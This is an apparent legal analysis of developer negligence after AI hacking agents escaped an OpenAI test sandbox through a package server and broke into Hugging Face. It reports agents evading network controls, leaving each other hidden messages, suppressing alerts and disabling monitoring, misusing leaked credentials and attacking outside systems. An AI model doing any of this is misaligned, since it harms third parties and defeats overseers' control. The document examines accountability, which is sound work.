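ExploitGym measures how well a model can find and use flaws in real software, and OpenAI was relying on real software, Artifactory, to keep the agents off the internet, so the better a model was at the test, the less OpenAI could trust the barrier. On this argument, the claimant has to show only that a careful developer would have expected Artifactory to contain some flaw that an expert hacker could find, not that anyone knew about the particular flaw. Artifactory apparently contained several. The software developer Simon Willison noted in July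 that JFrog's release notes for a repaired version credited OpenAI with finding eight (Willison (2026)), though OpenAI may have learned of most of them only after the break-in.

OpenAI can answer that all software has flaws and every sandbox depends on software, so by this argument any hacking test would be careless. The claimant's best reply is that OpenAI needed a second barrier that didn't share the first one's weaknesses. OpenAI did have some separate network controls, and on July 9 they blocked an agent that had broken out of its virtual computer, but the agent then got around them through the package server. Cameron calls that server a route out that OpenAI deliberately provided.

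OpenAI could have closed that route by loading the necessary packages before the test and disconnecting the server. This would have been less convenient, because nobody knows in advance which packages an agent will want, and it might have lowered the scores a little. For a test of how well a model can break into software, the inconvenience seems worth accepting under Hand's formula.

OpenAI had also turned off safeguards for the test. It needed to turn off the filters that block hacking, but it is less obvious why it left out the other safeguards that its customers' models have. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds. Such instructions shouldn't make a model much worse at breaking into the computer it is supposed to attack. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that using these instructions, together with the software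 that surrounds the model in Codex, could cut the model's tendency to attack systems outside the exercise to less than 1% of the previous level.

OpenAI ran these experiments too late to show what it knew in July. They are better evidence of causation, but not conclusive. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in a podcast that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). If each had been 1% as likely to join, about seven still would have. The attack would have been much smaller, but one agent might have been enough to break in.

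### Watching and stopping

The barge owner in Hand's case was at fault for leaving the barge unattended, even though other people had let it break loose. In the same way, a developer's duty of care requires it to keep watching for an escape after it has built the sandbox, and to stop the agents if one happens.

This argument largely avoids the zero-day problem because it doesn't depend on how the agents got out. They reached the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8 and first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, about 76 hours later. When an alert reached OpenAI's staff on July 19, they began shutting down the tests within about five and a half hours. Anyone who noticed the escape in the first two days would have had plenty of time to prevent the break-in.

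OpenAI's own account helps the claimant here. The company says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had long used this technique to supervise internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research runs. A claimant can ask why the company watched agents that were writing its code more closely than agents that it had told to hack.

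OpenAI might say that it trusted the sandbox, or that watching every research run would have cost too much. It could also point out that monitoring can fail. According to Boone, California's complaint notes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But arguing that monitoring wouldn't have worked would be awkward, because OpenAI said in August that it would have.

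### Early signs in May

On May 8, an agent that could not complete its task offline tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. From May 12, agents used the server to leave messages for one another. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone noticed these events when they happened. But around May 26, when agents first got online through the server, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

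A careful developer would at least have told its security staff, found out how the agents had got online and checked whether others had done the same. OpenAI's report does not describe what the team did. According to Salib, an employee deleted the message board without raising an alarm, perhaps because they had noticed only one agent using it. Salib was speaking partly from memory, and the employee may have had a better reason. He also suggests that only people who saw agents break out all the time would think one case unimportant. That would explain the lack of alarm but not do much to excuse it, because a developer whose agents are always trying to get out has more reason to check whether they are succeeding.

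A wider search might have turned up a worse incident from the same day, when agents in unrelated research found leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create projects on Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July break-in, but foreseeability doesn't require a connection. If OpenAI's staff had looked, they could have learned six weeks before the break-in that its agents would use strangers' credentials on Hugging Face.

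It is less clear that a better response in May would have prevented the harm, because closing the route agents used in May would not have closed the one they used in July. The claimant's more ambitious argument is that OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In the cases OpenAI examined, training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common over part of the model's training. If OpenAI had stopped this in May, the model might have been less dangerous. But OpenAI's expert could reply that all leading models cheat to some extent, and a jury might well be unsure.

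No outsider has publicly examined the May events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered only June 26 to July 13. A claimant would need the internal team's messages and could get them only through discovery.

### The alert of June 27

Agents took administrator control of the package server on June 26. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to agents scanning its research network. The staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to post messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until they overloaded it and it stopped working.

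The advice not to stop looks like the clearest mistake in the record. By then staff knew that a hacking agent had turned part of its sandbox into a tool for reaching other systems. A careful developer would have paused the run until somebody knew how far the agents had got, which might have taken a day or two. In OpenAI's defence, a hacking test will set off alarms that look like hacking, and the staff may have believed everything was still inside the company. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons.

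Causation is harder for the claimant to prove. OpenAI can argue that if it had stopped on June 27, it would have made the same repairs and restarted the tests a few days later. The agents would then have found the same unknown flaw, and the break-in would have happened a week earlier. This argument is quite good because it matches what OpenAI did when it discovered the takeover on July 5.

The claimant can reply that a proper investigation in June would have changed the later decisions. OpenAI says that in early July neither the message board nor the significance of agents communicating with one another was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Staff had found the board on June 27, and if they had explained it to those leaders, the leaders might have kept the tests off for longer.

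OpenAI can be liable even if its leaders did not know. An employer is liable for the carelessness of its on-call staff as well as its managers. Under the hacking statutes, it is important to identify one employee who knew enough, but in a negligence claim, a company's failure to pass information on can itself be careless.

### The takeover and the restart

OpenAI's staff responded much better on July 5. After finding an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had administrator control, they took the server offline, preserved its contents for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they stopped giving new research runs a shared credential, blocked the functions that agents had exploited, and restricted the requests that agents could make. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so the repairs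 seemed to be working.

However, the repairs mostly closed routes that OpenAI already knew about, and Artifactory still connected the agents to the outside world. OpenAI knew by then that its agents could find new flaws in Artifactory, because they had used one to take it over. A careful developer would have asked what else they might find. OpenAI could have had security specialists, or one of its own models, attack the rebuilt server before relying on it.

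OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again by 12:06 a.m. UTC on July 8, late afternoon on July 7 in San Francisco.

The restart is probably the claimant's best evidence, because several modest precautions would have made a difference:

- OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests off until somebody had tried hard to break the rebuilt server. This would have prevented the break-in if the specialists had found the flaw, or if OpenAI had stopped relying on the server.
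- It could have run the tests without the server. The agents might have found another way out, but they would have lost the one they used.
- It could have restarted with a few agents and an engineer watching them. The engineer would have had about three days to notice the escape and stop it.

None of these would have required OpenAI to abandon safety testing, and a short delay would have done little harm compared with a break-in at another company. OpenAI's best answer is that its staff reasonably believed the repairs had worked. A jury could accept this, but it would want to know who made the decision and whether that person knew about the events of May and June. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California alleges more than 80 escapes, and the jury would also want to know how many came before July 7. If staff already knew about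 many of them, their confidence would look much less reasonable.

### What OpenAI says about the warnings

OpenAI concedes in its report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." This concession drew much attention and was the basis of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It isn't an admission of negligence, because OpenAI wrote "could" rather than "should", and a careful person can miss a signal that looks obvious afterwards.

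The point about hindsight is fair for the first messages between agents, which nobody seems to have noticed, but much weaker for the June 27 alert. Staff received that alert the same day, investigated it and decided not to stop the test, so a jury wouldn't need hindsight to judge that decision.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Either would suffice in a negligence case, because a developer that ignores a warning has responded badly, and one that misses it may not have been watching carefully enough. Jurors will probably be angrier if somebody read the warning and dismissed it.

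### Which failures are easiest to prove?

Containment can fail in several ways, and some are much easier to prove careless than others. The table puts the easiest first.

| What went wrong | Example | What the claimant must show | The developer's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Irregular's tests, which were online by mistake | Nobody properly checked the connection | Checking was the other firm's job |
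| A known flaw left open | Agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines on July 19 through a publicly known flaw | The developer knew or should have known of the flaw and had time to fix it | The flaw had only just become public |
| Ignored warnings | The June 27 alert | A careful person would have stopped the test, and stopping would have prevented the harm | The warning looked routine, and stopping would have changed nothing |
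| A wholly unknown flaw | The July 8 escape, if there had been no earlier warnings | A careful developer would not have relied on that barrier | Nobody could have known |

Misconfiguration comes first because a check would have taken little effort and would obviously have prevented the harm. A developer also cannot argue that leaving the test online by mistake had some benefit. The main dispute will be about which company should have checked.

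For a known flaw, the claimant needs evidence of when the developer learned of it, but can usually prove causation easily if the agents used that flaw. The July 19 incident harmed OpenAI's own systems, so it gives no outsider a claim, but it does show that OpenAI's research systems had ordinary weaknesses as well as unusual ones.

Ignored warnings are harder to rely on because the claimant has to persuade a jury of what would have happened if the staff had stopped the test. This ranking could change with the evidence. A message in which a manager told staff to ignore an alert because a deadline was close would help the claimant more than most misconfigurations would.

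The photographer would have the hardest time proving carelessness. The agent that deleted the archive also got out through an unknown flaw in a package server, but there is no evidence of an earlier warning. Unless discovery produced something like the June 27 alert, the photographer would have to argue that a careful developer wouldn't have relied on the server at all. Hugging Face could make the same argument and also use the warnings, so its case for breach is considerably stronger.

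### Did someone leave the door open?

Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's models escaped because the company disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment, not because the models were so powerful. She concludes that "someone left the door open." She also quotes two security specialists: Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who blamed poor containment "with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research, who suggested that if a model escapes its sandbox, somebody built the sandbox wrong.

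Klonick was writing on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, and the report only partly supports her. It attributes the July 8 escape to an unknown flaw rather than a misconfigured setting, so "left the door open" makes the case sound easier to prove than it is. But the report also revealed the June 27 decision and the quick restart, which support her broader claim that this was a failure by people at an ordinary company.

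She also points out that the story of a model too capable to contain suits OpenAI, because its apology then also advertises the model. That story is less useful in court, because if OpenAI emphasises how good its models are at hacking, jurors may reasonably expect it to have built a stronger sandbox and watched it more closely.

Salib is more sympathetic. He believes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to prevent these break-ins, and points out that these models try to cheat on their safety tests, whereas an airplane doesn't. He is probably right about the staff's intentions, but negligence doesn't require bad ones. His comparison helps OpenAI a little, because containing something that is looking for a way out is harder than testing an ordinary machine. But OpenAI had already seen its agents looking for ways out, which weakens this defense.

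### Later repairs as evidence

After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, put high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, and expanded its monitoring so that the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. A claimant would want to show a jury these changes and ask why OpenAI hadn't made them all in June.

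In California, a claimant usually can't use precautions taken after an event to prove carelessness. If the precautions would have made the event less likely, section 1151 of the Evidence Code makes evidence of them "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event". Lawmakers didn't want companies to leave something dangerous unrepaired for fear that the repair would count against them. A repair is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful company will learn from an accident it could not reasonably have expected.

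The rule would exclude only the changes OpenAI made after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI made its first repairs on July 5 and 6, so the claimant can use them as evidence of what the company already knew. OpenAI would like to use them too, as evidence of care.

It also bars only one use of the evidence, so a claimant can sometimes introduce a later repair for another purpose:

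- **To show that a precaution was possible.** If OpenAI's witness testifies that a hacking test cannot run without a package server, the claimant can show that OpenAI later removed the server. OpenAI can avoid this by conceding that the precaution was possible and arguing only that it seemed unnecessary.
- **To contradict a witness.** In *Daggett v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1957), the California Supreme Court let the claimants show that a railway had replaced a crossing signal, because a railway witness had described the old type as the safest. An OpenAI engineer who called the July sandbox the safest available would invite the same treatment.
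- **To show who was in control.** If Anthropic and Irregular disagreed about who was responsible for the internet connection in their tests, a later change to it might help show which of them controlled it.

OpenAI's technical report would need some editing before a jury saw it. Section 1151 doesn't exclude the timeline or the sentence about early signals, because neither is a repair, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. The chapter listing OpenAI's improvements does describe repairs, so the section can exclude it as proof of carelessness. Admissibility is less clear for OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. The claimant could offer that claim to prove causation, but a judge might doubt that jurors would consider it only for causation. It may be safer to have an expert test a monitoring tool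 that existed before July on the agents' logs, without mentioning what OpenAI did afterwards.

The rule also doesn't stop a claimant from *seeing* evidence of later repairs in discovery. Engineers who propose a repair often explain what was wrong before, and may mention that somebody suggested the same repair months earlier. That earlier suggestion would be admissible and very useful.

### Why the rule matters less in products cases

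In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was injured in an accident involving an off-road vehicle called a Scout, and blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to malleable iron. The California Supreme Court let him use the change as evidence for his strict liability claim. It reasoned that section 1151 covers proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and a strict liability claimant doesn't have to prove either. The court also doubted that excluding the evidence would encourage repairs, because a company that sells thousands of vehicles would not leave a dangerous part in them, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one claimant from mentioning the replacement.

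This could help people harmed by a model that is already on sale. Suppose that after the accountant's agent deletes the photographer's archive, the developer releases an update that makes the agent ask before deleting files. In a California products claim, the photographer could present the update as the safer design that the developer should have used from the start. Because developers update their models often, claimants would frequently have such evidence. If the photographer also sued for negligence, the judge would have to tell jurors to consider the update for the products claim but ignore it for the negligence claim, which would be hard for them to do.

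Developers will prefer to defend such claims in federal court when they can. Since 1997, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 has expressly barred using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect in a product or its design. Hugging Face would gain little from *Ault* in either court, because its best claim is that OpenAI ran a test carelessly.

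## Can the model's behaviour alone be evidence of carelessness?

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in gives a claimant dates, alerts and decisions to argue about, but few victims will have anything comparable. The photographer knows that an agent deleted the archive, and perhaps which company developed the agent. But that company holds the agent's logs and training records, and employs the engineers who could explain them. Courts have long had a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself when the victim can prove what happened but not why.

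### What a claimant can find out before trial

In California, a claimant who reaches discovery can demand anything relevant that isn't privileged, including inadmissible material that might reasonably lead to admissible evidence. The photographer could ask for the agent's transcripts, the package server's logs, the sandbox's settings and the messages in which staff discussed alerts. Training records would also be useful, since they might show that training had rewarded the model for probing systems it was supposed to leave alone. If the developer objects that some of this is a trade secret, the judge can restrict it to the claimant's lawyers and experts. Reviewing the material can be expensive, because experts charge by the hour and there may be a lot to read. Anthropic had to search about 481 million transcripts to look for its own incidents.

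The developer can also withhold some material that involved its lawyers. Confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are privileged, and California separately protects lawyers' work product. Notes that reveal a lawyer's own thinking are always protected. Tests a consultant ran for a lawyer are protected unless withholding them would be unfair to the other side. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so the developer must hand over the logs the agent produced before any lawyer was involved. The claimant would most like to read the internal investigation that explains those logs, but the developer may be able to withhold it if its lawyers commissioned it.

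Courts have disagreed about whether companies must hand over reports from such investigations after data breaches. In 2017 a federal judge in California let the credit bureau Experian withhold a report that the security firm Mandiant had written for its lawyers. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia made the bank Capital One hand over a Mandiant report, because the bank would have wanted much the same report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. An AI developer has to investigate an escape in order to fix its sandbox, so its position looks more like Capital One's. A careful legal department could still commission a frank report for the lawyers and give the engineers a separate, blander one.

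### From a flour barrel to the Evidence Code

The rule is called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", and it comes from the Court of Exchequer's decision in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). A man was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from an upper window and hit him. He remembered nothing of the blow, and no witness could explain why the barrel fell. The trial judge thought there was no evidence of negligence, but Chief Baron Pollock disagreed on appeal. He said that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be "preposterous" to make the injured man call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. The dealer could give an innocent explanation if he had one.

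The modern version in California has three conditions, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025) puts to jurors roughly like this:

1. The harm ordinarily would not have happened unless someone was negligent.
2. Something that only the defendant controlled caused it.
3. The claimant's own voluntary actions did not cause or contribute to it.

A claimant who proves all three gets less help than Pollock seemed to offer. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 646* (1970) makes the rule a presumption "affecting the burden of producing evidence". If the developer offers no evidence in reply, the jury must find it negligent. But under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 604* (1965), the presumption lasts only until the developer introduces evidence that could support a finding in its favour. A developer with a sandbox will always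 have such evidence, because an engineer can testify about the sandbox. The jury then weighs all the evidence in the ordinary way, and may still infer carelessness from the accident but doesn't have to.

That remaining inference can get a claimant past summary judgment. In the California Supreme Court's *Brown v. Poway Unified School Dist.* (1993), a computer repairman slipped on a slice of lunch meat in a school district's hallway, and nobody knew how it got there. The school district was entitled to win without a trial unless the rule allowed a jury to infer an employee's negligence. The court decided that it did not, because no explanation for the meat was more probable than the others. An employee or a visitor might have dropped it, an animal might have carried it in, or it might have fallen off one of the computers the man was delivering.

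### Who controlled the test?

A claimant should have little trouble meeting the second and third conditions. The photographer's developer will say that it didn't write the flawed software in its package server. OpenAI could say the same, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI hosted that third-party software internally. A company that chooses, installs and runs a barrier controls it.

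Control is harder to show where two companies ran the test. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access during testing. A claimant might cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man went into hospital to have his appendix out and woke up with an injured shoulder. California's supreme court let him use the rule against all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him while he was unconscious, and left them to explain the injury. Wilkinson, a legal writer, quotes the court's reasoning that the chief evidence is often "practically accessible to the defendant but inaccessible to the injured party". The same is true of evidence held by a developer and its testing firm. However, courts have mostly limited *Ybarra* to hospital patients, to whom everybody in the room owes special care.

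On the third condition, the developer may point out that the photographer was still using a password that had leaked years earlier. But California's courts use this condition to check whether the defendant was probably responsible, not whether the victim was blameless, and the photographer's use of a leaked password doesn't make it more likely that the developer was careful.

### Do agents usually escape because someone was careless?

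The first condition is the difficult one. In a 2018 case about automatic elevator doors that closed on a passenger, the New Jersey Courts said that this condition "requires a probability assessment". The jury needs to know what share of escapes involve carelessness, which is easy to confuse with how much carelessness raises the chance of an escape.

Suppose developers run 1,000 hacking tests, 100 of them carelessly. Agents escape from 10% of the careless tests and 1% of the careful ones. Carelessness makes an escape ten times as likely, but careful tests still produce nearly half of the escapes because there are nine times as many of them.

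| Careless tests, out of 1,000 | Escape rate when careless | Escape rate when careful | Escapes from careless tests | Escapes from careful tests | Share that involved carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| 300 | 10% | 2% | 30 | 14 | 68% |

The second row shows what may happen as models get better at hacking and more of them get past careful developers: the inference fails. In the third row the industry as a whole is sloppier, and the inference works again. (A developer could therefore find itself arguing that its competitors are all very careful.)

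Nobody knows how often carelessness causes such break-ins. In the first three that Anthropic found, the cause was a live internet connection that nobody had checked, which helps claimants. But all three came from one testing firm's environment, and developers have presumably not found or disclosed every escape. Jurors also can't draw on their own experience, as they could with a falling barrel. The New York State Courts' *3.02 Res Ipsa Loquitor* notes that experts can "bridge the gap" when a case lies outside common knowledge, and California allows this too. The experts would still have to agree on what normally goes wrong in such tests, which are only a few years old. Many American courts refused to apply the rule to early airplane crashes for a similar reason, and changed their minds once flying had become routine.

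A claimant who wants a court to infer negligence from an event alone has better odds if that event is the model's escape from a closed test rather than its misbehaviour. Models cheat, lie and probe their surroundings even when careful people train them, so misbehaviour alone is weak evidence that the developer was careless. Getting from a closed test to a stranger's server is stronger evidence, because developers close their tests precisely to contain models that misbehave. Pollock thought that people who keep barrels in a warehouse have a duty to see that they don't roll out. The developer will reply that barrels, unlike models, don't try to escape. Cattle do, and a California statute forbids jurors to infer negligence merely because a car hit somebody's animal on a highway. That statute applies only to livestock, but it suggests that lawmakers did not think an animal's escape proves its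 owner was careless.

The rule also tends to be strongest when the claimant has other evidence of carelessness. If someone left a test online by mistake, the escape is evidence of carelessness, but the settings file would also show the mistake. If the agent used a flaw that nobody knew about, as in the photographer's case, the claimant has no other evidence and the inference is weak. The rule would be most useful if nobody could say how the agent got out, perhaps because it had deleted the logs, since a developer that can't explain its own agent's escape probably wasn't watching it closely.

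### The malfunction rule for products

Products liability law similarly lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails and the claimant can't say what was wrong with it. Section 3 of the Restatement on products liability requires that the incident be "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and not result solely from other causes. An easy example is a new car whose brakes fail on the way home from the dealer.

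The Third Circuit applied the malfunction rule narrowly in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026). A woman in the US Virgin Islands said that the airbags of her 14-year-old Ford had gone off by themselves and made her crash. The car's control module had recorded neither the airbags going off nor the crash, and nobody could explain why. Her expert proposed taking the module apart, but nobody did. The court held that she couldn't use the malfunction rule while the module could still be examined, and that her evidence was too weak in any case. It acknowledged that other courts are split on whether the product has to be lost or destroyed for the rule to apply.

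If courts follow *Coates*, a person harmed by an AI model on sale may have trouble relying on the inference, because the accident doesn't destroy the model and the developer still has a perfect copy. But some courts also allow the inference when the product is "inaccessible", and a model that runs only on the developer's servers is inaccessible to everyone else until a judge orders the developer to provide access. Even with a copy, a claimant could run the model a thousand times without seeing it repeat the harmful behaviour.

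Developers can also point to a court's refusal to apply the rule where the alleged failure was a known risk of the product, described in Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021). They publish long documents about the ways their models misbehave, and will say that unwanted behaviour is a known risk too. This would be a bad reason to excuse a developer whose agent hacks somebody, since a warning to customers does not protect a stranger.

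The products rule doesn't help anyway when a model escapes from a test, because Section 3 requires a defect that existed at the time of sale or distribution. Nobody had sold or distributed the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring the malfunction rule into negligence, where it would also cover unreleased models. The examples are mostly about chatbots, such as one that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, or one that agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Ramakrishnan expects the families would usually find evidence of carelessness eventually, but thinks they shouldn't have to. Searching costs money, and the expense and uncertainty reduce what families can get in a settlement or deter them from suing.

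Under the weaker form of the proposal, a claimant could get the question of breach to the jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without expert or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. The stronger form would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Under either form, the claimant would still have to establish duty, causation and damage.

| Rule | What the claimant must show on breach | Effect of the developer's evidence of care | Who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced? |
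|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A failure to take reasonable care | The jury weighs it | The developer |
| Res ipsa loquitur in California | The three conditions | The presumption disappears, but the jury may still infer carelessness | The developer |
| Ramakrishnan's weaker form | A clear malfunction | The jury weighs it against the malfunction | The developer |
| Ramakrishnan's stronger form | A clear malfunction | The developer must persuade the jury | The claimant |

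In California, the weaker form would change only the first step, since the judge would assume that such events ordinarily happen through carelessness instead of asking whether they do. Ramakrishnan's justification is that an egregious malfunction means the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have revealed, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. That is persuasive for a chatbot on sale but less so for a model being tested. A developer may run a hacking test because it suspects the model is dangerous, and knowing about the danger is then no sign of carelessness. For unreleased models, the inference of carelessness would be fairer if it rested on the failure of the containment rather than on the model's character.

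Ramakrishnan offers two possible definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The first covers the attack on Hugging Face. But some models in Irregular's tests attacked real websites that they seem to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and a human hacker who honestly made the same mistake might have committed no crime. The first definition could therefore leave out the tests with the most obvious human error. The second would include them, since website owners clearly expect AI companies not to test hacking agents on their sites.

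The stronger form, which would make developers disprove carelessness, is a much bigger step. Under the California Legislature's *California § 606* (1965), some presumptions move the burden of proof to the other side, including the one for breaking a safety statute. Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, calls the two doctrines "kissing cousins" because each proves negligence from a generalization and leaves the defendant to show why its case is different. But the legislature put res ipsa loquitur in the weaker category of presumptions, which don't move the burden of proof. A California judge who wanted to move that burden to developers would have to do it under another name or wait for the legislature to act.

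The difficulty of finding independent experts is a good practical reason for some rule of this kind. Ramakrishnan points out that many people who understand frontier models well enough to testify used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testers need the companies' permission to examine their models. A claimant may therefore have all the documents and nobody to explain them. The weaker form only gets such a claimant in front of a jury, where nobody will contradict the developer's experts when they testify about how careful it was. The stronger form helps such a claimant more, because a jury that can't decide whom to believe must find against the developer.

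### Does an escaped agent resemble a car that runs a red light?

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without looking at the data inside the car.

The example's appeal depends partly on how we judge human drivers. A person who runs a red light is careless at that moment, but any carelessness behind a self-driving car running one happened months earlier, when someone designed or tested the software. Even an excellent manufacturer's cars might run one light in a hundred million. It is still reasonable to infer carelessness, because stopping at red lights is a basic and easily tested part of driving, and the company chose to put the car on a public road.

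The comparison with cars carries over quite well to agents on sale. Not breaking into other people's computers is about as basic for an agent as stopping at a red light is for a car. If the Australian's agent really did hack a booking system to get him into a fitness class, its developer should have to explain how that happened. The comparison carries over less well to an isolated test, because there the developer hasn't vouched for the model's behaviour. A closer comparison would be a prototype car that crashes through the wall of a test track, and the question would be how strong the developer's containment was.

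### Would the rule make developers more secretive?

Ramakrishnan worries that liability in general tempts developers not to look for risks or disclose them, since a company proven to have known of a danger can owe punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of drugs and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. AI developers face much weaker requirements, although most of the people who could discover the risks work for them.

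The malfunction rule would ease this problem in one way. If a claimant can reach the jury without an incriminating memo, a company gains less by not writing one. Under the stronger form of the rule, the company would want good records because it would need them to prove that it had been careful.

But the malfunction rule makes disclosing the *incident* more expensive. Several victims in 2026 learned about the intrusions only because a developer told them. If the model's behaviour is enough to reach a jury, a developer that tells the victim what happened also hands over most of the victim's case on breach. Suppose a break-in causes $1 million of recoverable loss, and the victim has a 20% chance of discovering who did it without being told. If a claim has a 30% chance of success, the developer can expect to pay $300,000 if it discloses and $60,000 if it stays silent, so silence saves it $240,000.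 If the rule raises the chance of success to 60%, silence saves it $480,000.

Ramakrishnan also considers the objection that claimants who needn't prove fault have less reason to uncover and publicise what happened inside the company, but answers that they will investigate anyway in the hope of punitive damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, has alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. Ramakrishnan also thinks it wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Both points are fair, but they assume that the victim knows whom to sue, as the Raines did, and that often isn't obvious when an agent has broken into a server.

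Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures address this more directly by making a developer that harmed someone and failed to discover and disclose the incident pay damages beyond compensation. In the example above, a developer that kept quiet would face a claim in only one case in five, so the additional damages would have to exceed $4 million, on top of $1 million in compensation, to make silence unprofitable. Legislators could also reserve the stronger form of the malfunction rule for developers that hid an incident or failed to keep usable logs. (The European Union has gone partway towards this, with court orders for disclosure and a presumption against companies that don't comply.) A developer that told its victims promptly would keep the benefit of the ordinary burden of proof, though people would argue about what counts as prompt.

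## Does it excuse the developer that the model chose the act?

Even if a jury finds that the developer was careless, the developer can argue that its carelessness didn't cause the harm, because the agent, not anyone at the company, decided to break in. California has barred the crudest version of this argument by statute. But the claimant must still prove that the carelessness caused the loss, and the developer can try to make someone else pay part of the damages.

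### Did the carelessness make a difference?

Under California's "substantial factor" test, a claim normally fails if the harm would have happened anyway, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation*. An exception applies when two causes would each have been enough alone. If escaped agents from two careless developers wiped the photographer's archive at the same moment, neither developer could avoid liability by blaming the other.

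The developer's carelessness must have caused the damage; it isn't enough that its model did. If the developer carelessly skipped a week of safety tests, the photographer must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have acted on it. Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be very hard to prove, because nobody can trace what went on inside the model.

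Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation from claimants when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

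A California case cited by Ramakrishnan fits an unwatched test even better. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this. Nobody saw it happen. The state supreme court made the motel's owners prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that left a hacking agent unwatched has similarly deprived the victim of evidence. However, the motel had broken a safety statute, so a judge could easily refuse to extend the case to AI.

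### Was the harm one of the risks?

Legal cause limits liability further. Under the Restatement, the harm must have resulted from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. Handing it over was careless because the child might shoot someone. But the gun's weight broke the toe, and an unloaded gun would have done the same, so the hunter's carelessness is not the legal cause of the injury.

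Running a hacking agent in a weak sandbox is careless mainly because the agent might get out and break into other people's computers. The agent's decision to do so is the risk the developer should have guarded against, so it is a poor excuse. The photographer's loss also falls within that risk, since intruders often destroy data. If the photographer had instead heard about the break-in, driven too fast to the studio and hit a tree, the developer probably wouldn't have to pay for the car.

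### Can a model's choice break the chain?

A later choice by another *person* can sometimes relieve a careless defendant of liability. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, and the defendant has to prove it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames somebody's later crime must show that it could not reasonably have foreseen a crime of that type. If the later conduct was wrongful but not criminal, the Council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider it "highly unusual or an extraordinary response to the situation".

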